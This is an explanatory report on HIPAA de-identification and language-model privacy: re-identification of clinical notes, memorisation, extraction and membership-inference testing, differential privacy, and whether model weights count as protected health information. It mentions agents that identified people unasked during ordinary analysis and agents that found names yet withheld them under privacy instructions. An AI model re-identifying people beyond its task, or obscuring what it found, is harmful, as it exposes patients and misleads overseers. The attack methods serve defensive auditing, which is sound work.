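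The NYU result is a closer case, because the hospital system's own researchers tested its notes. But they found that about one guess in 300 would be right, and OCR accepts that properly de-identified data still carry some risk of re-identification. Their finding falls short of "clear and direct knowledge" that the notes could identify someone. The answer would be different if a test had let them confidently identify particular patients.

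OCR's reasoning is dated, however. In 2012 it could assume that few recipients had the skill to re-identify records, but any company with access to a current language model now has a similar ability for a few dollars. OCR could reasonably say that a hospital sending detailed notes to an AI developer knows what the developer's models can do. It has not said so, and a hospital may still rely on the guidance as written.

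*K-anonymity decay* suggests that a doctor who reveals a patient's details to a chatbot one at a time may fail the actual knowledge condition, because the doctor knows who the patient is. That knowledge can't be enough on its own, since every hospital knows who its patients are. The doctor would have to know that the chatbot company could identify the patient. The researchers found no enforcement case or HHS guidance on this question.

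### What an expert should now count as reasonably available

Expert Determination adapts more easily, because the expert has to consider what the recipient could do with other "reasonably available" information. Obituaries and fundraising pages were public before language models existed, but an expert could assume that nobody would check them against a million patients by hand. At Lermen's prices, searching for a million patients would still cost between $1 million and $4 million, but searching for the thousand with the rarest diseases would cost a few thousand dollars. An expert can no longer dismiss a public source because searching it would take too long, and should look most closely at the patients with the most distinctive stories.

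The expert can test whether the notes are traceable by having a language model try to identify a sample of patients. The notes are still PHI until the expert approves them, so an agent that types details from them into a search engine may be disclosing PHI to the search company. The hospital needs business associate agreements that cover the searches, or a copy of the public sources on its own computers.

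The expert should also read the record of what the agent searched for and found, because an answer that names no one is weak evidence that a note cannot be traced to the patient. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions, the share of people whom the models named fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already found it.

Language models can also check records for risky details before release. In *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records*, Falis, Gruber and colleagues had a model flag unusual facts that might reveal a patient. It found some, but many of its warnings were false alarms, so a person still has to review them.

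### When a recipient outside HIPAA re-identifies someone

Re-identified information becomes PHI again when held by a hospital or its business associate, but HIPAA does not bind a software company that is neither. If such a company re-identifies a patient, the hospital has not broken the Privacy Rule, provided it de-identified the records properly. HIPAA also does not require the hospital to tell the patient, because the records it released were not PHI. Once the hospital learns of the re-identification, though, it probably cannot send the same company more data of the same kind under Safe Harbor.

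HHS notes that "other laws may apply" to de-identified data, and California has the most specific one. Assembly Bill 713, passed in 2020, prohibits any business or other person from re-identifying, or trying to re-identify, patient information de-identified under HIPAA's methods. The law makes exceptions for a covered entity's treatment, payment and operations, for public health, for some research and where another law requires re-identification. A holder of the data may also hire someone to test the de-identification, if the contract bans any other use of the results and requires the tester to return or destroy them.

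The California law also covers contracts to sell or license such data. If either party lives or does business in the state, the contract must forbid re-identification and bar the buyer or licensee from passing the data to anyone who hasn't accepted terms at least as strict. Businesses that sell or disclose the data must say so in their privacy policies and name the HIPAA method they used to de-identify it. Re-identified information becomes subject to privacy law again. State officials enforce the ban on re-identification, and the law gives patients no right to sue over violations.

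Texas also bans re-identifying patients without any legally required consent or authorisation. In most other states, protection depends mainly on the contract. A company that breaks a public promise not to re-identify anyone could also face FTC enforcement.

A hospital should therefore ban re-identification in every contract, wherever the recipient is. The hospital can sue a recipient that breaks the ban, but it may never learn of the breach. The patient usually can't sue, because she is not a party to the contract. Many contracts forbid only attempts to identify someone, but Wen and Li cite research in which AI agents worked out people's identities during ordinary analysis not meant as an attack. A better clause also forbids the recipient to give the records to a model that can search the web, and requires the recipient to report any accidental identification, delete the result and not use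 it.

### Whether HHS should revise Safe Harbor

Jiang's team want HHS to stop treating data as either identified or safe. They propose access rules that become stricter as the risk of re-identification rises, with vetting of researchers, regular outside audits and digital watermarks that would show where a leaked copy came from. Hospitals would tell patients when and how others use their data, and explain that de-identification reduces the risk without removing it. The Justice Department already takes a similar view for some purposes. Since April 2025, one of its rules has restricted transfers of health data on more than 10,000 Americans to China and several other countries, even if the data are de-identified.

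Ford and colleagues think the practical risk of re-identification is very low if hospitals control access. Britain's health service increasingly keeps records in secure environments, where approved researchers can work on them but can't take copies away or bring in other data to match them with. In that setting an attacker would need an approved project, an identifier that de-identification had missed, and a way to tell a real name from the invented ones around it. They cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical notes. They know of no patient re-identified through MIMIC, which researchers around the world have used for years. They also argue that refusing to share notes does harm, because research on conditions such as mental illness depends on them.

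This evidence is weaker than it looks. The review dates from 2011, long before language models could do this work, and a company that re-identified patients for profit would have no reason to publish what it had done. The team's risk formula counts only identifiers that the software missed, so it leaves out the clues in the rest of the text. One team member also works for Akrivia Health, which runs secure databases of this kind. The team's strongest point is that someone who wants a stranger's medical history has easier ways to get it than re-identifying a research file. Thieves took more than 90 million American health records between 2019 and 2021, mostly from hospitals' own systems, where the names were still attached.

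The disagreement is mostly about where the data go. Ford's argument covers notes that stay in a controlled environment, while Safe Harbor lets a hospital send de-identified notes to anyone without a contract. A developer can sometimes train its model inside the hospital's environment, but anything the model has memorised could leave with it.

For ordinary tables, the federal test and the 0.04% estimate still support Safe Harbor reasonably well. The case for change is much stronger for free text. HHS could keep the list of eighteen identifiers and add a condition for notes, such as a contract that forbids re-identification and limits who may receive them. This would add little burden for hospitals, because careful ones already ask for such contracts, and it would give OCR a rule to enforce when a hospital sends notes to a company without a contract.

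## Testing whether a model reproduces its training records

A developer that trains a model inside a hospital's secure environment may take away only the weights. Those weights can still carry patient records if the model has memorised them, meaning that it retains particular training examples and can reproduce them. Language models do memorise clinical notes. In a 2026 test, someone who knew only what an appointment reminder shows could sometimes get a model to disclose that a patient had HIV or had had an abortion. A hospital can measure memorisation before it releases a model and can reduce it, but the only defence with a mathematical guarantee usually makes the model considerably less accurate.

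### Why models memorise

Most words in a clinical note follow patterns that thousands of notes share, such as "breath" after "shortness of", so a model can learn to predict them without storing any particular note. A patient's phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can only learn to predict it by storing some of it.

A model is much more likely to reproduce a training record that appears repeatedly. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data they used to fine-tune four small models. From one of them, a version of Llama, they recovered 16% of the values that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. From a Gemma model of similar size, they recovered almost none of the values that appeared ten times and 62%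 of those that appeared fifty times. Hospital notes repeat a lot of text because doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's and edit it.

*Memory Dial* (2026) reports that models memorise common sequences more easily than rare ones. Rare text is still a privacy risk because, unlike a common phrase, it may describe a single patient. Models can also memorise some rare text without many repetitions. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that models memorise both rare and repeated text, and that other training text tends to make them forget the repeated passages, which helps explain why those need so many copies.

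Larger models memorise more, and so do models that train for a long time on little data, because each pass repeats the same records. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to diagnose patients, and saved a copy after each pass. Memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, but the model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh, so stopping at the most accurate version doesn't prevent memorisation.

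How much a model memorises also depends on its training task. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a model to sort bank customers' questions and output a four-digit code with each answer. When the question included the code, the model learned to copy it, and even 64 repetitions left almost no sign of memorisation. When the question omitted the code, 16 repetitions were usually enough for the model to rank the right one first among all 10,000 possibilities. This suggests that an AI scribe trained to turn transcripts into notes is less likely to memorise patients' details than a model trained to write whole notes from a few facts, because the scribe can copy those details from the transcript.

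### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting a model to output memorised training data. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. Someone attempting this usually already has the record and checks whether the model predicts it better than it predicts similar records from outside the training data.

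The fact that a person's record was in a model's training data can be sensitive by itself. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a successful membership inference attack on a model fine-tuned on health records could expose a patient's health information. The harm depends on how the developer chose the records. If a model was trained on everyone a hospital treated, membership shows only that the person was a patient there, but if it was trained only on an HIV clinic's patients, membership reveals the diagnosis.

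Researchers usually report membership tests as an AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Noor and colleagues found that membership scores are a poor guide to what can be extracted from a model. In a wider set of their experiments, a membership test reached an AUC above 0.96 on several models, but when they used the same kind of score to predict which planted values they could extract, the AUC was only 0.54. A hospital therefore has to test a model's output directly to find out what it will reveal.

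### Measuring memorisation with Social Security numbers

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the standard measurement in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They added one sentence containing a Social Security number to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on the collection. When given the first few digits, the model completed the number, even though it was much too small to have stored all its training text.

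To measure this, the tester invents a random nine-digit number, adds it to the training data in a fixed sentence, and trains the model as usual. The tester then has the model calculate how likely it is to produce each of the billion possible numbers in that sentence, and sorts them from most to least likely. Because the number is random, it can only come near the top of the list through memorisation. Carlini's team turned its rank into a score called exposure:

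exposure = log2(number of possible secrets) − log2(rank of the true secret)

| Rank of the planted number among a billion | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

Each extra point in the score halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need to find the planted number. The score can't go above about 30 for nine-digit numbers, because a number can't rank higher than first. In one experiment the planted number, 281265017, ranked first and was about 15 times as likely as the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit.

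Ranking a billion numbers takes a long time, so testers can score a sample and fit a curve to estimate the planted number's rank. The estimated exposure can exceed 30 when the planted number scores far better than the rest. In the team's trials, extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

A lower exposure score doesn't mean a number is safe. Carlini's team trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, which contained ten real Social Security and credit card numbers. They extracted three, including one of the six Social Security numbers. Another Social Security number had an exposure of 22, which puts it among the model's top 240 or so guesses. The model might never print it, but someone could find it by checking those guesses one by one.

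The test works best for comparing ways of training. Google used it on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Even phrases planted 10,000 times among about a billion sequences reached an exposure of only 10. A hospital fine-tuning a model on 10,000 records has far less other text to dilute each record.

Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that the result can easily change with how the secrets are planted. In their bank model, codes planted four times had a typical exposure of 3.4 when every planted code appeared four times, but 13.3, the maximum for four-digit codes, when the same run also included codes with more repetitions. Codes planted late in training scored highest when each step changed the weights by a similar amount, while codes planted early scored highest when the steps shrank over time. A tester who plants one set of secrets in one way could therefore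 miss memorisation that another design would reveal.

### What tests on patient records found

How much a model discloses about a patient depends heavily on what the tester already knows about her. Early evidence suggested that a name alone reveals little. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT on about 1.2 million MIMIC notes after inserting invented names where the curators had removed the real ones. They gave the model a patient's name and had it rank thousands of possible diagnoses. The ranking had an AUC of 0.61, while listing the diagnoses from most to least common scored 0.93. Adding the patient's name to every sentence in the training notes barely improved the model's ranking.

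A tester who knew only the name therefore learned nothing useful. But BERT fills in blanks instead of generating text, and only 0.3% of the sentences in the original experiment mentioned a patient's surname. Lehman's team warned that text-generating models might leak more, and advised researchers to release only models trained on de-identified notes.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on lists of diagnosis, drug and test codes from de-identified records instead of notes. They ran it many times for each patient and looked for sensitive diagnoses that appeared in more than 30% of the runs, after removing codes directly related to the condition. When they gave the model only the patient's age, no sensitive diagnosis passed that threshold. When they gave it the first 50 codes in the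 record, it predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients and was correct for 72% of them.

Someone who has 50 codes from a patient's chart already knows a lot about her, and a correct prediction from those codes may reflect medical inference rather than memorization. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which a doctor might also have suspected. More worryingly, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little except falls and a short emergency visit. To distinguish memorization from inference, the researchers changed the patients' ages and ran the model again. In the two examples they describe in detail, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. Attempts to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data (membership inference)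 also had little success, even with a long stretch of each record.

Text models trained on identifiable notes leaked far more. When Li's team gave their fine-tuned model the beginning of each of its 10,000 training records, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. Their example of a name is a doctor's signature, so some of the 901 names probably belong to staff. When the model was given the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a record, about 2% of its output matched the original in runs of at least 30 tokens, compared with about 28% when it was given 500 tokens. Someone would need part of a record to get these results, but the output contained details from the rest of it.

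In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested how much someone could learn about a patient from a model, depending on what they already knew. They trained a version of the open model Qwen on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from 192 family practices. They then prompted it with increasing amounts of information about a patient and checked whether the note it wrote disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses. They also tested matched patients whose notes were not in the training data, because a model can guess some diagnoses from age and sex alone.

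| What the tester knew | Average AUC, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Gain over patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, job, marital status, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

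The last row should concern hospitals most, because a billing clerk, a relative or anyone who sees an appointment reminder could know those details. None of the details reveals a diagnosis, so the tester learned something new from the model's output. Outputs that contained copied text drew on an average of 2.8 notes, so details of one visit brought out information from others. The gains in the first three rows were near zero, which means the little the model got right about those patients was mostly inferred from general patterns.

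The AUCs cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. For HIV, that was about a third of outputs on average. About half of the patients in the test had each diagnosis, so a disclosure would be less reliable in a population where few people have it. The researchers also trained the model only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and they tested it before the further training that turns a text generator into a chatbot. The results show that such leaks can happen, but not how often they would happen in a finished product.

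They also found that counting copied text overstates the harm. In the appointment test, 36% of the copied tokens came from templates, such as a standard list of symptoms the patient doesn't have. Nearly half of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes.

### Defences short of differential privacy

De-identifying the notes before training removes most of the details that worked in Ronaghi's test, so a tester would have little to prompt the model with when seeking a particular patient's notes. The model might still reproduce a de-identified note, but the reader would then have to work out whose it was. Some identifiers also remain. In 200 outputs from the Yale model, reviewers found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use or family circumstances, most of which Safe Harbor allows hospitals to keep.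 The main drawback, as with de-identification generally, is the loss of dates.

Removing duplicate text takes few resources, and *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) calls it particularly effective. It works less well on notes that doctors have copied and edited, because the copies differ slightly. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes how small differences also undermined another defence. The developers left some words out of the training calculation so that the model would never learn a whole passage. The method chose which words to leave out based on the 50 tokens before them. When copies differed by one token, it left out different words in each, so the model could learn the whole passage from the copies together.

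Hospitals can search for near-copies instead, but the notes from each visit will still mention a patient's diabetes in different words. Keeping only the patient's latest note would remove most of the repetition, but it would also remove the history that a predictive model needs.

An output filter checks the model's text before the user sees it and can block phone numbers or long passages that match a training record. It would miss many of the disclosures in Ronaghi's test, where the model could reveal a diagnosis by paraphrasing or by naming a medicine. It would also block harmless template text unless someone listed the templates as exceptions. A filter that looks for copied passages needs a searchable copy of the training notes, which the hospital then has to secure. Filters don't protect against someone who has the weights and can run the model without a filter.

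Limiting access is the simplest protection for a model trained on identifiable notes. The hospital can keep the weights on its own servers, log and cap queries, and hide the model's probabilities. Carlini's team needed those probabilities and roughly 100,000 queries to extract one number, so these limits would have stopped that method. They would help less against Ronaghi's method, which needs only the text the model writes. Limiting access also means the hospital can't share or sell the model. Internal use is still a problem, because the hospital can block a billing clerk's searches of therapy notes but has no comparable way to keep the clerk from getting text the model memorised from them.

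Carlini's team tried three standard techniques for preventing a model from fitting its training data too closely, and none reduced memorisation. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared four approaches, including machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a finished model. They found that corrections after training generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently than differential privacy did. These corrections carry no guarantee, so a hospital would have to test each corrected model.

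### Differential privacy and what it buys

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a trained model. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in S] + δ

Differential privacy requires that training be almost as likely to produce any given model without a particular record as with it. Epsilon (ε) sets how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller value gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, often one in 100,000.

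If we ignore delta, the definition limits what anyone can learn about whether a person was in the data. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the person was included, then studies the model. Training is at most e^ε times as likely to produce that model with the person's record as without it, so the odds can rise to at most e^ε to 1, a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table also includes an observer who starts out 1% sure.

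| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

Differential privacy gives patients meaningful protection at an epsilon of 1, but at 8 it allows an attacker, in the worst case, to be nearly certain that a patient's record was in the training data. A hospital therefore learns very little about how well its patients are protected from a vendor that advertises differential privacy without giving its epsilon.

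The usual training method caps how much each record can change the weights in one step, which is called clipping, then adds enough random noise to hide any single record's effect. Clipping without the noise is not enough. In Noor's experiments, it cut the extraction rate for the Llama model at ten repetitions from 64% to almost zero, but at fifty repetitions every planted value was extracted. For one of the Gemma models, clipping increased extraction at fifty repetitions.

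With noise added and epsilon set to 5, Noor's team extracted none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts across the four models. They got the same result with epsilon at 3 and 8. Carlini's team had also found very little exposure, even when epsilon was so large that the guarantee was meaningless. In practice, a little noise seems to protect training records much better than the worst-case table suggests.

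But differential privacy can severely reduce accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Noor's Llama model fell from 79% to 47%, and the larger Gemma model from 87% to 74%. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) tested models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.52 without differential privacy and at best 0.33 with epsilon at 6. The best private method took 38 to 49 hours to train, compared with 3 hours without privacy. Membership inference fell to chance, but its AUC had been only 0.57 without differential privacy, so the hospital would have given up much accuracy and trained for far longer to remove a small measured risk.

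*PrivMedChat* (2026) reports a smaller loss in quality for a medical chatbot. With epsilon at 7, the private chatbot got a higher overall rating than a model trained without privacy protections, but the raters were other language models, and the private chatbot had an extra stage of training on feedback. The private models also tended to favour the most common answer on a test of medical questions.

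The guarantee in these methods normally covers one training record, but a hospital patient may have many. If a patient has 20 notes, an epsilon of 1 per note becomes 20 for the patient. The guarantee therefore did not ensure the clean results that Noor's study observed at fifty repetitions. A hospital should ask for a guarantee per patient, which requires more noise or a cap on how many notes each patient contributes.

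Differential privacy also protects only the data it was applied to. One of Noor's models, VaultGemma, was trained with differential privacy from the start, but after ordinary fine-tuning it reproduced 46% of the values that had been planted fifty times in the fine-tuning data. Differential privacy also doesn't stop attribute inference, since a model can learn from other patients' records that a certain drug usually means HIV and apply that to anyone known to take it.

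### A test plan before release

Before releasing a model trained on patient records, a hospital or its vendor should:

1. Decide who will be able to use the model, whether they will have the weights, and what they could already know about a patient. A relative with an appointment reminder is a more realistic tester than a stranger with half a chart.
2. Set aside comparable patients before training starts, so that there is a group whose notes the model has never seen.
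3. Train a separate test copy with planted secrets, using the same settings as the real model. The secrets should include invented diagnoses as well as numbers, appear between one and fifty times, and sit both early and late in training. Some runs should use a single repetition count, and the secrets should be missing from the model's input.
4. Measure exposure and also try to extract the secrets, sampling several outputs for each. Noor's team found that results varied between training runs, so one test copy may mislead.
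5. Prompt the real model about real patients with each level of knowledge from the first step, and compare the training patients with those set aside. Reviewers should look for paraphrased diagnoses as well as copied text, and discount templates.
6. Repeat that test for patients with rare diseases, very old patients and those with the most notes, whom an average would hide.
7. Run membership inference if being in the training data would itself reveal a diagnosis.
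8. Test the finished product with its filters on, and the bare model too if anyone outside will receive the weights. Any further training means testing again.

The team should decide in advance what result would stop the release. The planted-secret runs take the most compute, because each needs another training run, but a hospital fine-tuning a small model can probably do several. All the tests that use real patients' records involve PHI and need the same security as the training data.

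If an attack extracts none of 800 planted numbers, the tester can be about 95% confident that the same attack would extract fewer than one in 260 numbers planted the same way. That figure doesn't cover a stronger attack, a different kind of secret, or a patient whose notes are repeated in the training data more often than the planted numbers were. If the developer releases the weights, people can keep trying new attacks for years, and the hospital can't take the weights back.

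## Deciding whether a trained model is itself protected health information

HHS has never said whether a trained model can be PHI, and no court seems to have ruled on it. The answer matters most when the weights leave the hospital without the records. If the weights are PHI, the hospital needs a legal basis to share them, and a vendor may have to delete them when its contract ends. If they aren't, HIPAA stops protecting them once training ends, even if someone could later extract a patient's diagnosis from them. The most defensible answer depends on the model. A hospital should treat a language model trained on identifiable notes as PHI until an expert finds that its recipients are very unlikely to learn anything about a particular patient from it.

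### What HHS has said

The closest thing to an official answer is in HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), the proposal to tighten the Security Rule. An advisory committee had asked HHS to clarify how HIPAA applies to AI, and HHS agreed that it should. In one sentence, HHS states that electronic PHI (ePHI), "including ePHI in AI training data, prediction models, and algorithm data", "is protected by the HIPAA Rules and all applicable standards and specifications" if it "is maintained by a regulated entity for covered functions". A regulated entity is a covered entity or a business associate.

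This protects any ePHI in a prediction model, but HHS doesn't say whether training puts any there. HHS might have meant that models contain patient data, or it might equally have meant the records a model reads and the scores it produces. It also doesn't define "algorithm data", which could mean weights, settings or logs.

The rest of the passage supports both readings. HHS notes that generative AI tools have output the names and personal information of people in their training data, and warns that training on patient data could lead to unlawful disclosures. It therefore accepts that a model can reveal information it was trained on. But HHS also wants hospitals to list their AI software in an inventory. The inventory would cover software that creates, receives, maintains or transmits ePHI, and also software that "interacts with ePHI", including through training. If HHS believed that every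 trained model maintains ePHI, it wouldn't have needed to add "interacts with". This is weak evidence, because HHS probably didn't choose the wording with this question in mind.

The phrase "for covered functions" also makes it unclear how HHS's sentence applies to research models. Covered functions are the activities that make an organisation a health plan, provider or clearinghouse. HHS says in a footnote that keeping ePHI for research under the Privacy Rule's research provisions is not a covered function. The sentence therefore covers a sepsis model that a hospital trains for its own wards, but seems not to cover the same model trained under a research waiver. Yet the definition of PHI has no exclusion for research, so the hospital's research records are still PHI. The footnote probably limits only HHS's sentence and doesn't change what counts as PHI.

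Lawyers also disagree about whether the sentence describes existing law. *AI Meets HIPAA Security*, by the law firm Bradley, treats it as a clarification of what the Security Rule already governs. *AI in Health Care* (Brown, 2025) says the proposed rule "would establish" it. Bradley's reading fits better, because HHS wrote in the present tense and explained that it had designed the Security Rule to be neutral about technology. Either way, the sentence is in the explanatory text and not in the proposed regulation, so finalising the proposal would not make it binding, though it does show how OCR might argue a case.

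### The request for information on clinical AI

On 23 December 2025, HHS published a notice in the Federal Register (2025) seeking public comment on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care. It drew 7,330 comments. HHS did not mention HIPAA or ask about the status of trained models in any of the ten numbered questions. Privacy appears in only one, listed with liability, indemnification and security, and that question covers only AI that is not a medical device.

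*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a Washington research group known as EPIC, urges HHS to put patient protections ahead of faster AI adoption. EPIC wants hospitals to get a patient's explicit consent before anyone trains AI on their data, even if it is de-identified, and to ask for that consent separately from the admission forms. It also wants organisations to reassess whether current de-identification methods still work.

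The consent proposal would give patients a say over the most common commercial use of their records, which hospitals can now allow without asking them. It would also leave gaps in the data, since patients who consent may differ from those who refuse or never reply. EPIC warns that AI systems may disclose the health information they take in, but its remedies address the training data, not the legal status of the finished model.

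Other commenters wanted help adopting AI. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, wrote that small businesses are adopting AI tools but still face significant barriers. In June 2026, HHS officials described the main themes of the responses. Health care organisations wanted HHS to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies, support them in introducing and governing AI, and help them evaluate tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026).

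HHS does not seem to have issued guidance on trained models since then. The November 2026 amendments are unlikely to help because they cover care coordination and patients' rights (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). Sahha's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* reports that Senator Cassidy's bill would have HHS write AI rules with the Food and Drug Administration and the federal health IT office. Those rules would limit the data developers use but might not settle whether the resulting weights are PHI.

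### The argument that weights are only statistics

The data protection authority of Hamburg, which enforces European privacy law in that German city, concluded in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. A language model splits text into tokens, so it might turn "Marlow" into "Mar" and "low". Training then adjusts weights that all tokens share. No single weight stands for Edith Marlow, and the weights record only how strongly pieces of text tend to follow one another. In the authority's view, people therefore can't demand that a company correct or delete their data in the model itself, although they keep those rights over what users type in and what the system produces.

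A hospital could make the same argument under HIPAA by comparing a model's weights to the average age of a health plan's members, which OCR does not treat as PHI. The comparison works well for simple models. Suppose a hospital fits a sepsis score with twelve coefficients to the records of 50,000 patients. The coefficients are too few to store those records, and if HIPAA treated them as PHI, the hospital would have trouble publishing the formula in a journal, though medical researchers have published risk scores this way for decades.

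The comparison is weaker for large models because enough averages can reveal an individual. If a plan reports that its ten members have an average age of 45, and that the average rises to 46 when one person joins, the new member must be 11 × 46 − 10 × 45 = 56. A large model has billions of numbers, and someone with copies from before and after fine-tuning can similarly look for what changed, though recovering a record that way is far harder.

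Some models also store their training records, not just statistics derived from them. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts what will happen to a patient by finding the most similar past patients, so the model file has to include those patients' data.

The point about tokens is weaker than it seems, because a printed chart is PHI even though none of its individual letters is about the patient. The Hamburg authority knew that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but argued that a personal detail in a model's output doesn't prove that the model stored it. The authority was right to be cautious. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, note that language models can produce nearly word-for-word copies of text they never trained on, so testers have to compare the output with the training data. When testers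 have done this with clinical models, however, some of the text did come from patients' notes.

### The argument that a model holds the records it can reproduce

California's legislature came close to this position in 2024, when it passed Assembly Bill 1008. From 1 January 2025, the bill amended the state's main consumer privacy law to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files, metadata and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A compressed file, like a model, is unreadable until a program processes it. In 2018 the scholars Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards made a related argument that, under European law, a model can count as personal data if an attacker can recover information about the people in its training data.

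HIPAA offers some support for the same conclusion. It protects PHI "in any form or medium". A cloud company is a business associate even if it holds only encrypted records that it can't read. Under § 164.502(d) of the Privacy Rule, disclosing the means of re-identifying de-identified records counts as disclosing PHI. If encrypted records and re-identification codes are both protected, a hospital can hardly argue that a model is exempt just because its weights look like meaningless numbers.

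Each of these comparisons has a limit. The words "any form or medium" mean that health information can be protected however it is stored, but this doesn't mean that a model contains any. Decrypting a file returns every record exactly, while a language model may reproduce fragments of a few. The rule on codes applies to a code or other means "designed to" enable re-identification, and a discharge summary model isn't designed to do that.

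A test based on what a model can output is also very broad. It would cover a phone number that appears only after 100,000 carefully chosen queries. It could also cover a correct guess about a patient whose record the model never saw, unless the law distinguished guesses from memorised facts.

Treating the weights as PHI might also have odd consequences for patients' rights. Patients can ask to see and correct PHI in the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them. If a hospital used a model to make such decisions, a patient might ask for her information in its weights, and the hospital would have no way to find it. The Hamburg authority thought that these rights cannot apply to a model. But the hospital's inability to find her information doesn't prove that the model has none, and may only mean that the rights are impractical here.

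California's law will rarely settle the question for a hospital. It applies to for-profit businesses above a certain size, and it exempts PHI that HIPAA governs. It also excludes lawfully public information, which includes much of the web text used to train chatbots. It leaves a gap like the one HHS left, because it states that personal information can exist in an AI system but doesn't specify when it does.

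### The argument that a model is a release whose risk an expert must judge

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the privacy regulators of the European Union, rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator, it said that regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

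- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model; and
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident.

The regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. It looks at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, what it did to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference. If the developer can't document this, the regulator may conclude that the developer hasn't shown the model is anonymous. The regulator can also order the developer to delete an unlawfully trained model.

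The Hamburg paper and the Board's opinion thus give different answers for the same language model. The opinion carries more weight because a national authority that doesn't follow it can face the Board's dispute procedure, while the Hamburg paper was only a discussion paper.

Tonekaboni and colleagues, who include the Harvard health law scholar Glenn Cohen, reach a similar view from the technical side. They classify a leak by what someone must already know to cause it and by what the model then reveals. A model that reproduces a patient's scan in response to a generic request needs wider testing and tighter access than one that reveals something only to a person who already has the patient's chart. They object that current law may treat these leaks alike, and call privacy risk "continuous rather than categorical".

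HIPAA's Expert Determination already works this way, and an expert could apply it to a model's weights. The European test is stricter in one respect: it considers anyone reasonably likely to try to identify patients, while HIPAA's expert considers the anticipated recipient. A model licensed to one hospital under a strict contract might therefore pass HIPAA's test but fail the European one.

The approach depends on tests that are still immature. Experts measure the risk in a table with widely used methods, but there is no agreed limit on how much a language model may reveal.

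### Which reading fits HIPAA best

HIPAA's Safe Harbor method of de-identification doesn't work for model weights, because nobody can find and remove the names in billions of numbers. So if the weights of a model trained on identifiable notes count as health information, the hospital needs an expert to de-identify them under HIPAA's other method, Expert Determination, before it can treat them as unprotected. If the weights are more like a summary statistic, such as patients' average age, the hospital doesn't need an expert.

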